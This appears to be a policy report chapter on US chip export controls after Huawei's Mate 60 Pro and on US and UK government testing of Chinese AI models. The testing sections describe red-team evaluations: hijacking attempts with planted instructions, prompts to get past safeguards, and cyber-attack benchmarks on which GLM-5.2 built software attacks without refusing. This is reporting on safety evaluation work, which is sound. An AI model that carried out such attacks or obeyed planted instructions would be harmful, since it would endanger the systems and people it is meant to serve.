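There were reasons to discount the discovery. A mining chip is easier to make than a phone processor because it lacks dense memory. The "7-nanometre" label was also open to dispute. In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, Jones (2022) compared the spacing of the chip's three main features with TSMC's and found that two matched TSMC's 10-nanometre generation, while the third was looser still. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, written for TechInsights, Abt said that SMIC's capacity was probably very limited.

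But SMIC had been developing the improved process that it later used for the Kirin since at least early 2020. CSIS concludes that in 2021 SMIC needed practice with its machines more than it needed new ones. The controls of October 2022, 78 days after the news of the mining chip, therefore came too late to deprive it of most of the equipment. (Those 78 days don't show that the mining chip prompted the controls, any more than the seven weeks in 2023 show that the phone did.)

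### From the phone to the new rules

| Date | Event | Days from the phone's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2022 | Press covers the teardown of the mining chip | 404 before |
| 7 October 2022 | First rules | 326 before |
| 10 March 2023 | Bloomberg reports that tighter equipment rules are on the way | 172 before |
| 28 June 2023 | Bloomberg reports a planned revision of the AI chip rules | 62 before |
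| 29 August 2023 | Huawei launches the Mate 60 Pro | 0 |
| 5 September 2023 | Press covers the phone's teardown; first White House comment | 7 after |
| 19 September 2023 | Commerce secretary testifies in the House | 21 after |
| 17 October 2023 | Commerce releases the new rules | 49 after |
| 17 November 2023 | Most of the new rules take effect | 80 after |

TechInsights identified the processor within a week of the launch, according to TechCentral's *Teardown of Huawei Mate60 Pro shows China’s chip breakthrough* (2023). The US government was more cautious. Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Details on Made-in-China Huawei Chip as Debate Grows* (2023) reported that the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said on 5 September that he wanted to know exactly what the processor was. A Commerce Department spokesperson, quoted in WTTL's *All Eyes on Phones*, was still calling it a "purported 7nm chip".

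Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China when the phone went on sale. On 19 September she told a US House committee that the news had upset her, but that she had no evidence SMIC could make such chips "at scale". By early October she was calling the reports "incredibly disturbing" and asking senators for more enforcement tools, according to The Standard's *US seeks tighter clamp after Huawei jolt*.

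Scale was a sensible thing to ask about, and some of the figures that CSIS collected bear on it. One industry source put SMIC's advanced capacity at 35,000 wafers a month, with about a third of it making 7-nanometre chips. At a 50% yield, that gives

35,000 × 1/3 × 550 × 0.50 × 12 = about 38 million phone processors a year

Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023 and up to 60 million in 2024. If the source was right, SMIC was already producing the chip at scale when Raimondo testified, but not yet in the quantities Huawei wanted.

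### Did the phone cause the October rules?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, introduced the chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), as a revision of the 2022 controls in light of 43 public comments. It gave the same explanation for the companion rule on chipmaking equipment. BIS did not present either rule as a reply to Huawei, and its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), does not mention the company or its phone.

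That is not strong evidence on its own, because an agency has good reasons not to admit that a phone launch embarrassed it into acting. Press reports from before the launch are better evidence, since nobody could have written them with the phone in mind. Bloomberg's *Biden Administration Set to Further Tighten Chipmaking Exports to China* (2023) reported that officials had briefed American companies by 10 March and hoped to announce equipment rules as early as April. In June, Bloomberg Law's *US Is Planning New AI Chip Export Controls Aimed at Nvidia* (2023) reported that changes to the AI chip rules were due in July.

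The 2022 rules restricted an AI chip only if it was both very powerful and able to exchange data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, slowed the data exchange and sold the resulting chip in China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS revised the AI chip rule, dropping the data-exchange test and adding a limit on computing power per unit of area. This stopped sales of the A800 but did not affect SMIC's production of phone processors.

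The equipment rule did affect SMIC, because it covered more types of machine. Reuters' *US poised to tighten restrictions on chip equipment exports to China* (2023) reported that the White House budget office had posted the rule for review on 4 October, 36 days after the phone's launch. Former officials told Reuters that the office generally posts such a rule after the departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy have agreed on it. Five weeks is very little time for four departments to draft and agree on such a complex rule.

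The phone may still have changed some details of the rules. *US warned China to expect updated export curbs this month* (Freifeld and Alper, 2023) cites an official who said at the end of September that the technical work was unfinished, so there was time to tighten some provisions, but no public evidence shows that anyone did. The phone probably made the rules harder to postpone or weaken, but the government would have issued very similar rules without it.

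### Measures that answered Huawei

The clearest US response to the Mate 60 Pro came in late 2023. According to Reuters' *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, the Commerce Department sent dozens of letters to American suppliers, suspending their permission to sell to SMIC's most advanced plant. Many suppliers had already stopped, but the letters halted millions of dollars' worth of materials and parts that at least one company, Entegris, had been shipping under a valid licence. The response came between one and four months after the phone's launch, and at least fourteen months after the July 2022 teardown of the mining chip.

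On 7 May 2024 the US Commerce Department revoked licences that had allowed Intel, Qualcomm and others to sell chips to Huawei. *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei* (Alper, Potkin and Shepardson, 2024) reports that some of the revocations took effect immediately. Republican committee chairs in the House had asked for this the previous September, but TechNode's *US revokes licenses for chip shipments to Huawei, impacting Intel and Qualcomm* (2024) links the timing to Huawei's launch in April of a laptop with an Intel processor. The department acted about a month after the laptop's launch and more than eight months after the launch of the Mate 60 Pro.

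The broadest response came on 2 December 2024, 461 days after the phone went on sale. BIS added 140 companies and other parties to the Entity List, including chipmakers that press reports had linked to Huawei. It also put new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need in order to work quickly. For some Chinese plants, the controls extended to foreign-made equipment containing US technology, but BIS exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands.

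In October 2024 TechInsights found a component made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. By early November, according to press reports, Commerce had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. On 15 January 2025 BIS issued a rule requiring all chip manufacturers to assume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for it. Commerce took about three weeks to address the problem by letter and about three months to address it by rule.

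Two days earlier, BIS had issued a separate rule on the worldwide spread of AI. The rule sorted countries into three groups and capped the number of advanced AI chips that most of them could import. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the next administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

### The tools, from fastest to slowest

| Tool | Who has to agree | Example | Speed |
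|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a company | A senior Commerce official | Nvidia, August 2022 | Immediate |
| Entity List addition | Majority of a committee from several departments | 13 Chinese entities, October 2023 | Same day as the announcement |
| Interim final rule | Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, then White House review | Chip and equipment rules, October 2023 | A month after release, at least eight months after work began |
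| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | RESTRICT Act, March 2023 | Never passed |

BIS can notify a company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. The regulations require the approval of only one senior official, who can give notice by telephone and confirm it in writing within two working days. On 26 August 2022 BIS used a letter to restrict Nvidia's two best AI chips, and six weeks later it applied similar limits to every company through the October 2022 rules. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so competitors can keep selling until they get one too. Commerce still uses letters, and in 2026 it used them to halt some equipment shipments to China's second-largest chipmaker, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*.

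The End-User Review Committee, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, can add a party to the Entity List by majority vote, and BIS does not have to invite comments first. On 17 October 2023, BIS listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries with immediate effect, while most of the rules it released that day took another month to take effect. But the list's restrictions apply only to the parties on it, and industry sources told CSIS that SMIC was buying American equipment through shell companies.

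A quick procedure also doesn't help if officials don't use it. BIS keeps a separate list of foreign firms whose use of American goods it has been unable to check. Its policy is to move a firm to the Entity List if it cannot complete a check within 60 days. In a letter to Sullivan, the Republican committee chairs McCaul and Gallagher (2023) complained that BIS had just removed 27 firms from this list after an average of 728 days without action.

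**Interim final rules.** An agency usually proposes a regulation and considers comments before adopting it. With an interim final rule, BIS adopts the regulation first and takes comments afterwards. It still has to define every restricted item precisely enough for a customs officer or a company lawyer to apply the rule, and get the other departments to agree. The rule applies to everyone, not only to companies that have received a letter.

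Senators introduced the RESTRICT Act on 7 March 2023 (National Law Review, *Chips Chatter*, 2023). The bill would have widened the Commerce Department's power over foreign technology that threatens national security, but it had not passed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Congress moved faster in 2018, when the Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its present powers, went from introduction to signature in six months as part of the annual defence authorization act. BIS needed no new law for any of its measures against Huawei.

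### Why the rules took so long

The United States published its equipment rules in October 2023, six months late if officials had expected to publish them in April. Part of the delay came from the Netherlands and Japan, which together with the United States dominate the supply of chipmaking machines. The three governments had agreed early in 2023 to coordinate, but each had to write its own regulations. Japan's took effect in late July and the Dutch ones in September, though Dutch companies could complete deliveries they already had licences for until 1 January 2024. The October rules aligned American controls with the Japanese and Dutch ones.

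China used the time to buy chipmaking equipment. Its imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data cited by CSIS. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

Even then, the allies' controls did not match. The Dutch government placed no limits on what its citizens could do in China, so Dutch engineers could still service many machines there after American engineers had to stop (Fortune, 2024). In April 2024 the US government was still pressing its allies to end such servicing.

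Diplomacy also affected the date. Freifeld and Alper's sources said officials wanted President Xi to attend a summit in San Francisco in November 2023 and did not want to publish the rules just before it. Any rules not ready by early October would probably have waited until after the summit. Officials had told Beijing to expect an update around the anniversary of the first rules, which made October a convenient deadline.

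American companies objected mainly to the United States imposing controls alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarized their comments in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Many argued that foreign manufacturers would design American parts out of their products and take over the Chinese market. Others found the 2022 rules too complicated, and one said that BIS had not seemed ready to explain them.

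Industry could not delay the 2022 rules this way, because BIS took comments only after issuing them. When some commenters asked for longer notice in future, BIS replied that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. It still gave 30 days' notice for most of the 2023 rules, which gave buyers a month to stock up.

One commenter doubted that the government could control what happened to equipment once it was in China, and warned that chipmakers there might resell whole production lines to military suppliers. BIS answered that its rules already required permission for such transfers and that equipment makers usually had staff on site.

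### What the phone showed about the controls

Chinese state media said the phone proved that American sanctions were ineffective. The claim had some merit in SMIC's case. The October 2022 rules were meant to push the company back to a standard older than 14 nanometres, but it instead moved from making simple 7-nanometre chips to making complex ones.

Republicans in Congress blamed the officials. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and other committee chairs wrote to the head of BIS on 14 September 2023 that the phone suggested a violation of US law (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They demanded full financial sanctions on SMIC and Huawei and criminal charges against their executives. Three weeks later, McCaul and Gallagher wrote that the controls were sound but the bureaucracy was administering them badly.

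The committee chairs were right that the department had approved large sales to Huawei and SMIC. Reuters found that between November 2020 and April 2021 it granted their suppliers licences worth about $103 billion. But Donald Trump was president for about half of that period, and officials were applying wording his administration had written. According to CSIS's sources, officials refused nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants after August 2021.

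Whether SMIC broke the law is less certain. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, accused it of buying machines for 28-nanometre production and using them for 7-nanometre production. One of CSIS's industry sources called the diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others said that no complete machines had been diverted. Nobody had published proof. SMIC had also bought much of its equipment legally before October 2022, and better enforcement could not have taken it back. On this evidence, late and badly worded rules explain more of SMIC's progress than poor enforcement does.

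The Biden administration believed the controls were working despite their gaps. Sullivan was still defending them on a visit to Beijing in August 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024). Huawei had used a 7-nanometre processor made by TSMC in its phones in 2018, and it took five years to return to that generation with a Chinese manufacturer. That is a long delay in this industry, but it is not a precise measure of the controls' effect, because SMIC was already behind TSMC when the controls began.

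The phone was also a poor test of the policy as designed. Washington was relying on the Netherlands and Japan to impose controls too, and the Dutch controls took effect three days after the phone went on sale.

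## Government testing of foreign AI models

The American and British governments can check foreign AI models themselves. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI, the AI Security Institute in London, test leading Chinese models soon after release, and in July 2026 they published an initial assessment of one within a week. By contrast, when Huawei's phone went on sale in 2023, a private company in Canada worked out what was inside it, and officials in Washington spent weeks seeking confirmation. Assessment is now among the fastest stages of the warning-response gap, but it is hard to find a decision that resulted from an assessment.

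Most of the Chinese models that government testers examine are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The testers do not need spies or the developer's permission. They cannot test a model that its developer keeps private.

### Two agencies without a law of their own

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided on its present form, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in June 2025 in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. No statute created it, though members of Congress have proposed one, so the government can change it quickly. After President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its published tests of Chinese models carry the older name.

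CAISI is part of NIST, the government's measurement laboratory, and answers to the commerce secretary through NIST's director. According to NIST, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI that may threaten national security, mainly through cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for hidden malicious behaviour.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that the director, Chris Fall, was resigning after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. CAISI published one assessment of a Chinese model three days before the news and another three days after it, so the change of director does not seem to have slowed its testing.

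The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at $15 million. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 50 engineers, with nothing left for computers. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In January 2026 the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

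UK AISI was also founded in 2023 and also has no statutory basis. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, answers to its ministers and has more than a hundred technical staff. Its job is to tell the government what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is, and it has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since it began.

Both agencies test American models by agreement with the companies. CAISI signed new agreements in May 2026 that let it examine models before release, and ExecutiveGov reports that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply a version with fewer safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Chinese developers have no such agreements with CAISI, so it usually cannot start testing their models until the day of release.

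### How a test works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in the most detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results, so low scores on other tests were unlikely to come from a faulty installation.

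The testers gave the model several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way. Some consisted of exam questions in mathematics and science. Others had tasks that took many steps, such as repairing faults in real software or turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. For these, each model worked inside a similar simple program that let it run commands and see the results, with a cap on how much text it could read and write.

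Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so an average of raw percentages would mean little. CAISI uses a method from school testing called item response theory, which treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. A computer estimates an ability score for every model and a difficulty score for every task at the same time, choosing the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

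odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% chance means odds of 9. Each 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten, and each 200 points by about three.

In its report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the best American model in the comparison, 1,260. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

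10^(460/400) = about 14

| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The 460-point gap matters a great deal on hard tasks but hardly at all on easy ones. A general worried about cyberattacks should not see the two models as equals, though a company that wants a chatbot for routine questions reasonably could.

The method's weakness is that it assumes a single ability, so one score can be a poor description of how a model does on different kinds of task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 800, solved 97% of one set of mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but only 32% of a set of hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

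### How long the tests took

The days in the table run from a model's release to the publication of the results.

| Model and developer | Released | Published | Days | Scope | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Repaired 25% of a set of software faults, against 63% for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 | Same report as R1 | The best DeepSeek model, but far behind American ones in software and cyber tasks |
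| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Four fields of capability, censorship, adoption | The best Chinese model yet, but only modestly better than V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most | Five fields of capability, cost | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Four fields of capability, security, safeguards | Level with an American model six months older, and four months older in cyber tasks |
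| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Cyber only | Well below the best American models, but better than GLM-5.2 |

Testing takes less time than the 253 days between R1's release and the report on it suggest. The White House did not tell CAISI to evaluate Chinese models until its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the report came out 69 days after the plan. By then R1 was no longer DeepSeek's best model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1 with American models that included GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1. The comparison could not show how close R1 had come to the best American models in January, which is what officials had wanted to know at the time.

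Officials also learn results before they are published. CAISI (2026) completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it nine days later. The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI was still updating it on the day it came out. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, said on 4 June that open models might be only five to seven months behind. UK AISI did not publish a similar estimate until the second half of July.

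The fastest test was also the narrowest. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 together, but the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not yet released the weights, which it had promised by 27 July. The model's overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

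The agencies also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack once in ten tries. This shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, badly protected network without human help, but not that it could break into a well-run bank, because the test network had no defenders. The result was known four days before the public could download the model.

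CAISI has also gained speed without narrowing its tests. It finished the GLM-5.2 assessment in 22 days, two weeks less than it took to publish on Kimi K2 Thinking, even though it tested more, including attempts to hijack the model with planted instructions and to get past its safeguards with prompts. Public hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, but the model did not refuse any of the tasks that asked it to build an attack on software.

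Even a month is long compared with the time between model releases. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker in which the median time between a leading laboratory's releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A full assessment that takes a month now lasts more than half the typical time before the developer releases a newer model.

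### Why estimates of China's lag differ

To estimate the lag in months, the testers find an older American model of about the same ability and count back to its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

In its own technical report, DeepSeek rated V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. Both claims can be true of the tests they are based on. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and the answers to public ones may be in a model's training data. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included two that are not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

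The choice of tests affects the estimated gap far more than statistical error does. If GPT-5 scores about 800 points, the best American score rose by 460 points in eight months, or about 57 a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, which is about half a month of progress at that rate. Using CAISI's benchmarks instead of DeepSeek's adds six months to the estimated gap.

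The published estimates also concern different groups of models and different skills.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with the American frontier, four fields | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models from any country with the best models overall | About 4 months |
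| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with the best closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into one index. Its four-month estimate is for open-weight models rather than Chinese ones, so it leaves out any closed Chinese model and would include an open American one. The two groups largely overlap because Chinese companies now make most of the best open models.

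UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range for the gap because the institute ran two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older. On simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute puts more trust in the short tasks because it has fewer networks to compare. It also says it made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

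CAISI's two figures seem to show China gaining two months between April and June, but some of that gain may come from a change in the test. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on all seven non-cyber benchmarks that appear in both reports. The GLM-5.2 report left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had solved 46% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 79%. Leaving out an area where Chinese models are weak makes them look closer to American models even if they have not improved.

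Estimates of the trend also differ. CAISI's chart in May showed the American lead widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* set that chart beside an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, in which the gap stayed roughly constant. UK AISI found that the cyber gap was shrinking from the 6 to 10 months it had been through most of 2025. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

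A lag measured in months does little to predict what comes next, because American progress is uneven. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open models would match the large jump in cyber skill that two American models had made in April 2026. One of these was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had judged too dangerous for general release. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes that by September an American developer had found Z.ai's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. If so, defenders had five months to prepare. The developer competes with Z.ai, however, so its evidence needs the same outside confirmation that the Admiralty wanted for Mulliner's reports about Krupp.

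The British figure is the most useful for a minister who has to protect hospitals and power stations, because it measures the skill that threatens them. CAISI's eight-month figure is a better guide to general competition. But even eight months is less than half the 19 months an ordinary American budget request takes to produce money.

### Do the testers serve a political purpose?

The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". Critics had good reason to suspect this. When CAISI published its DeepSeek report in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and credited the president's action plan for it. MeriTalk reported his words alongside the report's own cautions. CAISI had called its results preliminary and said that including a model was not a claim that it was superior "on any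 specific task or in general".

The choice of comparisons left more room for bias than the scoring did. The 2025 report tested how often models repeated Chinese government narratives, a measure on which American models were very unlikely to do worse than Chinese ones. MeriTalk noted that the report left out Grok, an American model with a record of producing misinformation.

The American and British reports also give different impressions of how V4 Pro's price compares with those of American models. In May 2026 CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much worse nor much more expensive per unit of text. V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark, which suggests that the prices are close. UK AISI compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had similar cyber skills, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50, about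 45 times as much.

But CAISI has also published plenty of findings that reflect well on Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper than the American model on five of seven benchmarks, and said that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than earlier Chinese models. It also chose its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, which prevents the easiest kind of manipulation, picking benchmarks to get a desired result. The best evidence in CAISI's favour is that UK AISI, using its own short tasks, found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and CAISI's cyber tests gave the same answer. The two governments have different interests, so they are unlikely to have invented the same error.

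CAISI therefore seems to have measured honestly, while Lutnick's summary looks like salesmanship. A more serious danger is that politicians may decide which results are published. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the testing unit. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials to protest about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, arguing that publication helps companies avoid unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). CAISI published the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after his letter. Either the instruction was narrower than the press had reported or somebody relaxed it.

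### From a test result to a decision

The AI Action Plan instructs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, which reach the public and the commerce secretary at about the same time. CAISI also works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and with the intelligence agencies. A NIST (2026) presentation lists tracking the competition with China among CAISI's main tasks.

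In June 2026 the president created a second route for testing with Executive Order 14409. According to Budd's letter, the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring the cyber skills of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the order's arrangement for government access to models before release as voluntary. That arrangement suits American companies, but there is little reason to expect a Chinese company to volunteer.

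The intelligence agencies gained more influence in October. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads a new body that coordinates federal AI policy and answers directly to the president and his chief of staff. None of the four leaders Trump named came from the Commerce Department. A classified finding can now reach the president in fewer steps than a CAISI report.

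Politicians have used the test results, but measures that resulted from them are harder to find. Lutnick used the DeepSeek report to warn people against using Chinese AI, but his warning was not binding. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, long before CAISI tested GLM-5.2. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Benchmarks cannot settle that accusation, because it concerns how the companies obtained their capabilities. In Britain, too, the National Cyber Security Centre had urged organizations to strengthen their defences before UK AISI published its estimate.

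Congress has come closest to acting on a government test of a foreign model. In a report of 20 November 2026, two House committees cited a NIST finding that Z.ai's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. They probably meant GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The committees used the finding to argue that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead, and they recommended new measures. They compared Chinese AI with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which a House committee had warned about in 2012 and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. But the NIST test was only part of their evidence, which also included company documents, classified briefings and the American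 developer's claim.

No public decision clearly followed from an evaluation. Officials may have acted in secret, and the committees' report has a classified annex. It may also be that nobody has tied the test results to a decision. In 1949 American officials knew what plutonium debris in an air sample would mean before any aircraft collected such a sample. No American official has publicly said what the government would do if a Chinese model came within, say, three months of the frontier.

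The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of its report. Under that deadline, the assessment of Kimi K3 would have come out four days sooner and that of GLM-5.2 four weeks sooner. An assessment that quick would probably have to be as narrow as the one of Kimi K3, and it would not shorten the later stages.

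Assessments under a proposed Senate bill would be much slower. In August 2026 the Republican Jon Husted and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced the China AI Power Report Act, one of four bills on Chinese technology. It would have the secretaries of commerce and state assess China's AI every year for three years, including its chips, factories, data centres and models. The subject has support in both parties, and a House committee had approved its own version by 47 votes to 0 in January, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The reports could cover the chip supply and smuggling that CAISI's benchmarks miss, but the first would be due 180 days after the bill became law. At the pace of 2026, a leading laboratory would release three more models in that time.

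## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: what Washington did after two Chinese AI releases

Twice in eighteen months, a Chinese AI model alarmed Washington and the American stock market. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI of Beijing released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. After R1, the US government restricted one more Nvidia chip, then backed down three months later. Within six days of K3's release, a White House official accused Moonshot of cheating, and four months after the release the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the rental of chips abroad. That practice had been growing since 2023, so measuring the response time from K3's release makes the government look much faster than it was.

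### DeepSeek R1 and the H20 chip

R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. On DeepSeek's published tests it did about as well as o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had fully released six weeks earlier, and DeepSeek made the weights free to download. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors feared that good AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the most any company had ever lost in a day.

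That day President Trump, a week into his term, said that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry and that cheaper AI would be a good thing. The next day his AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The first practical step was small and came before the crash, on 24 January, when the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek.

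DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it released in December 2024. It says it trained V3 on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Like the A800, the H800 complied with the October 2022 export rules, so Nvidia could sell it in China until Washington revised them a year later. As with SMIC's machines, the revision came too late to prevent the purchase.

In 2025 Nvidia was still selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to fit the 2023 export rules. The H20 is weak for training, but it has plenty of fast memory, which makes it good at running finished models. Reasoning models like R1 take more computing to run because they write at length before they answer, so R1 gave officials a new reason to worry about the H20.

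Bloomberg reported in late January that Trump officials were discussing limits on Nvidia's H20 chip. On 9 April, 79 days after R1's release, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. According to Nvidia, the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. R1 may have hastened the decision, but officials under Biden had already considered limits on the chip before R1's release.

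The restriction lasted 96 days. On 14 July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the change to trade talks over Chinese rare earths, and Sacks argued that Chinese companies cut off from American chips would buy Huawei's. In August Trump agreed to let the sales proceed in return for 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips, so China got fewer than Washington was willing to allow.

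Washington went further on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased the review of licences for certain chips. *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), by the data-centre hardware installer Introl, explains that officials would now judge applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming to refuse them. The conditions included a 25% tariff, a cap on volume and third-party testing. By the government's measure of computing power, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20.

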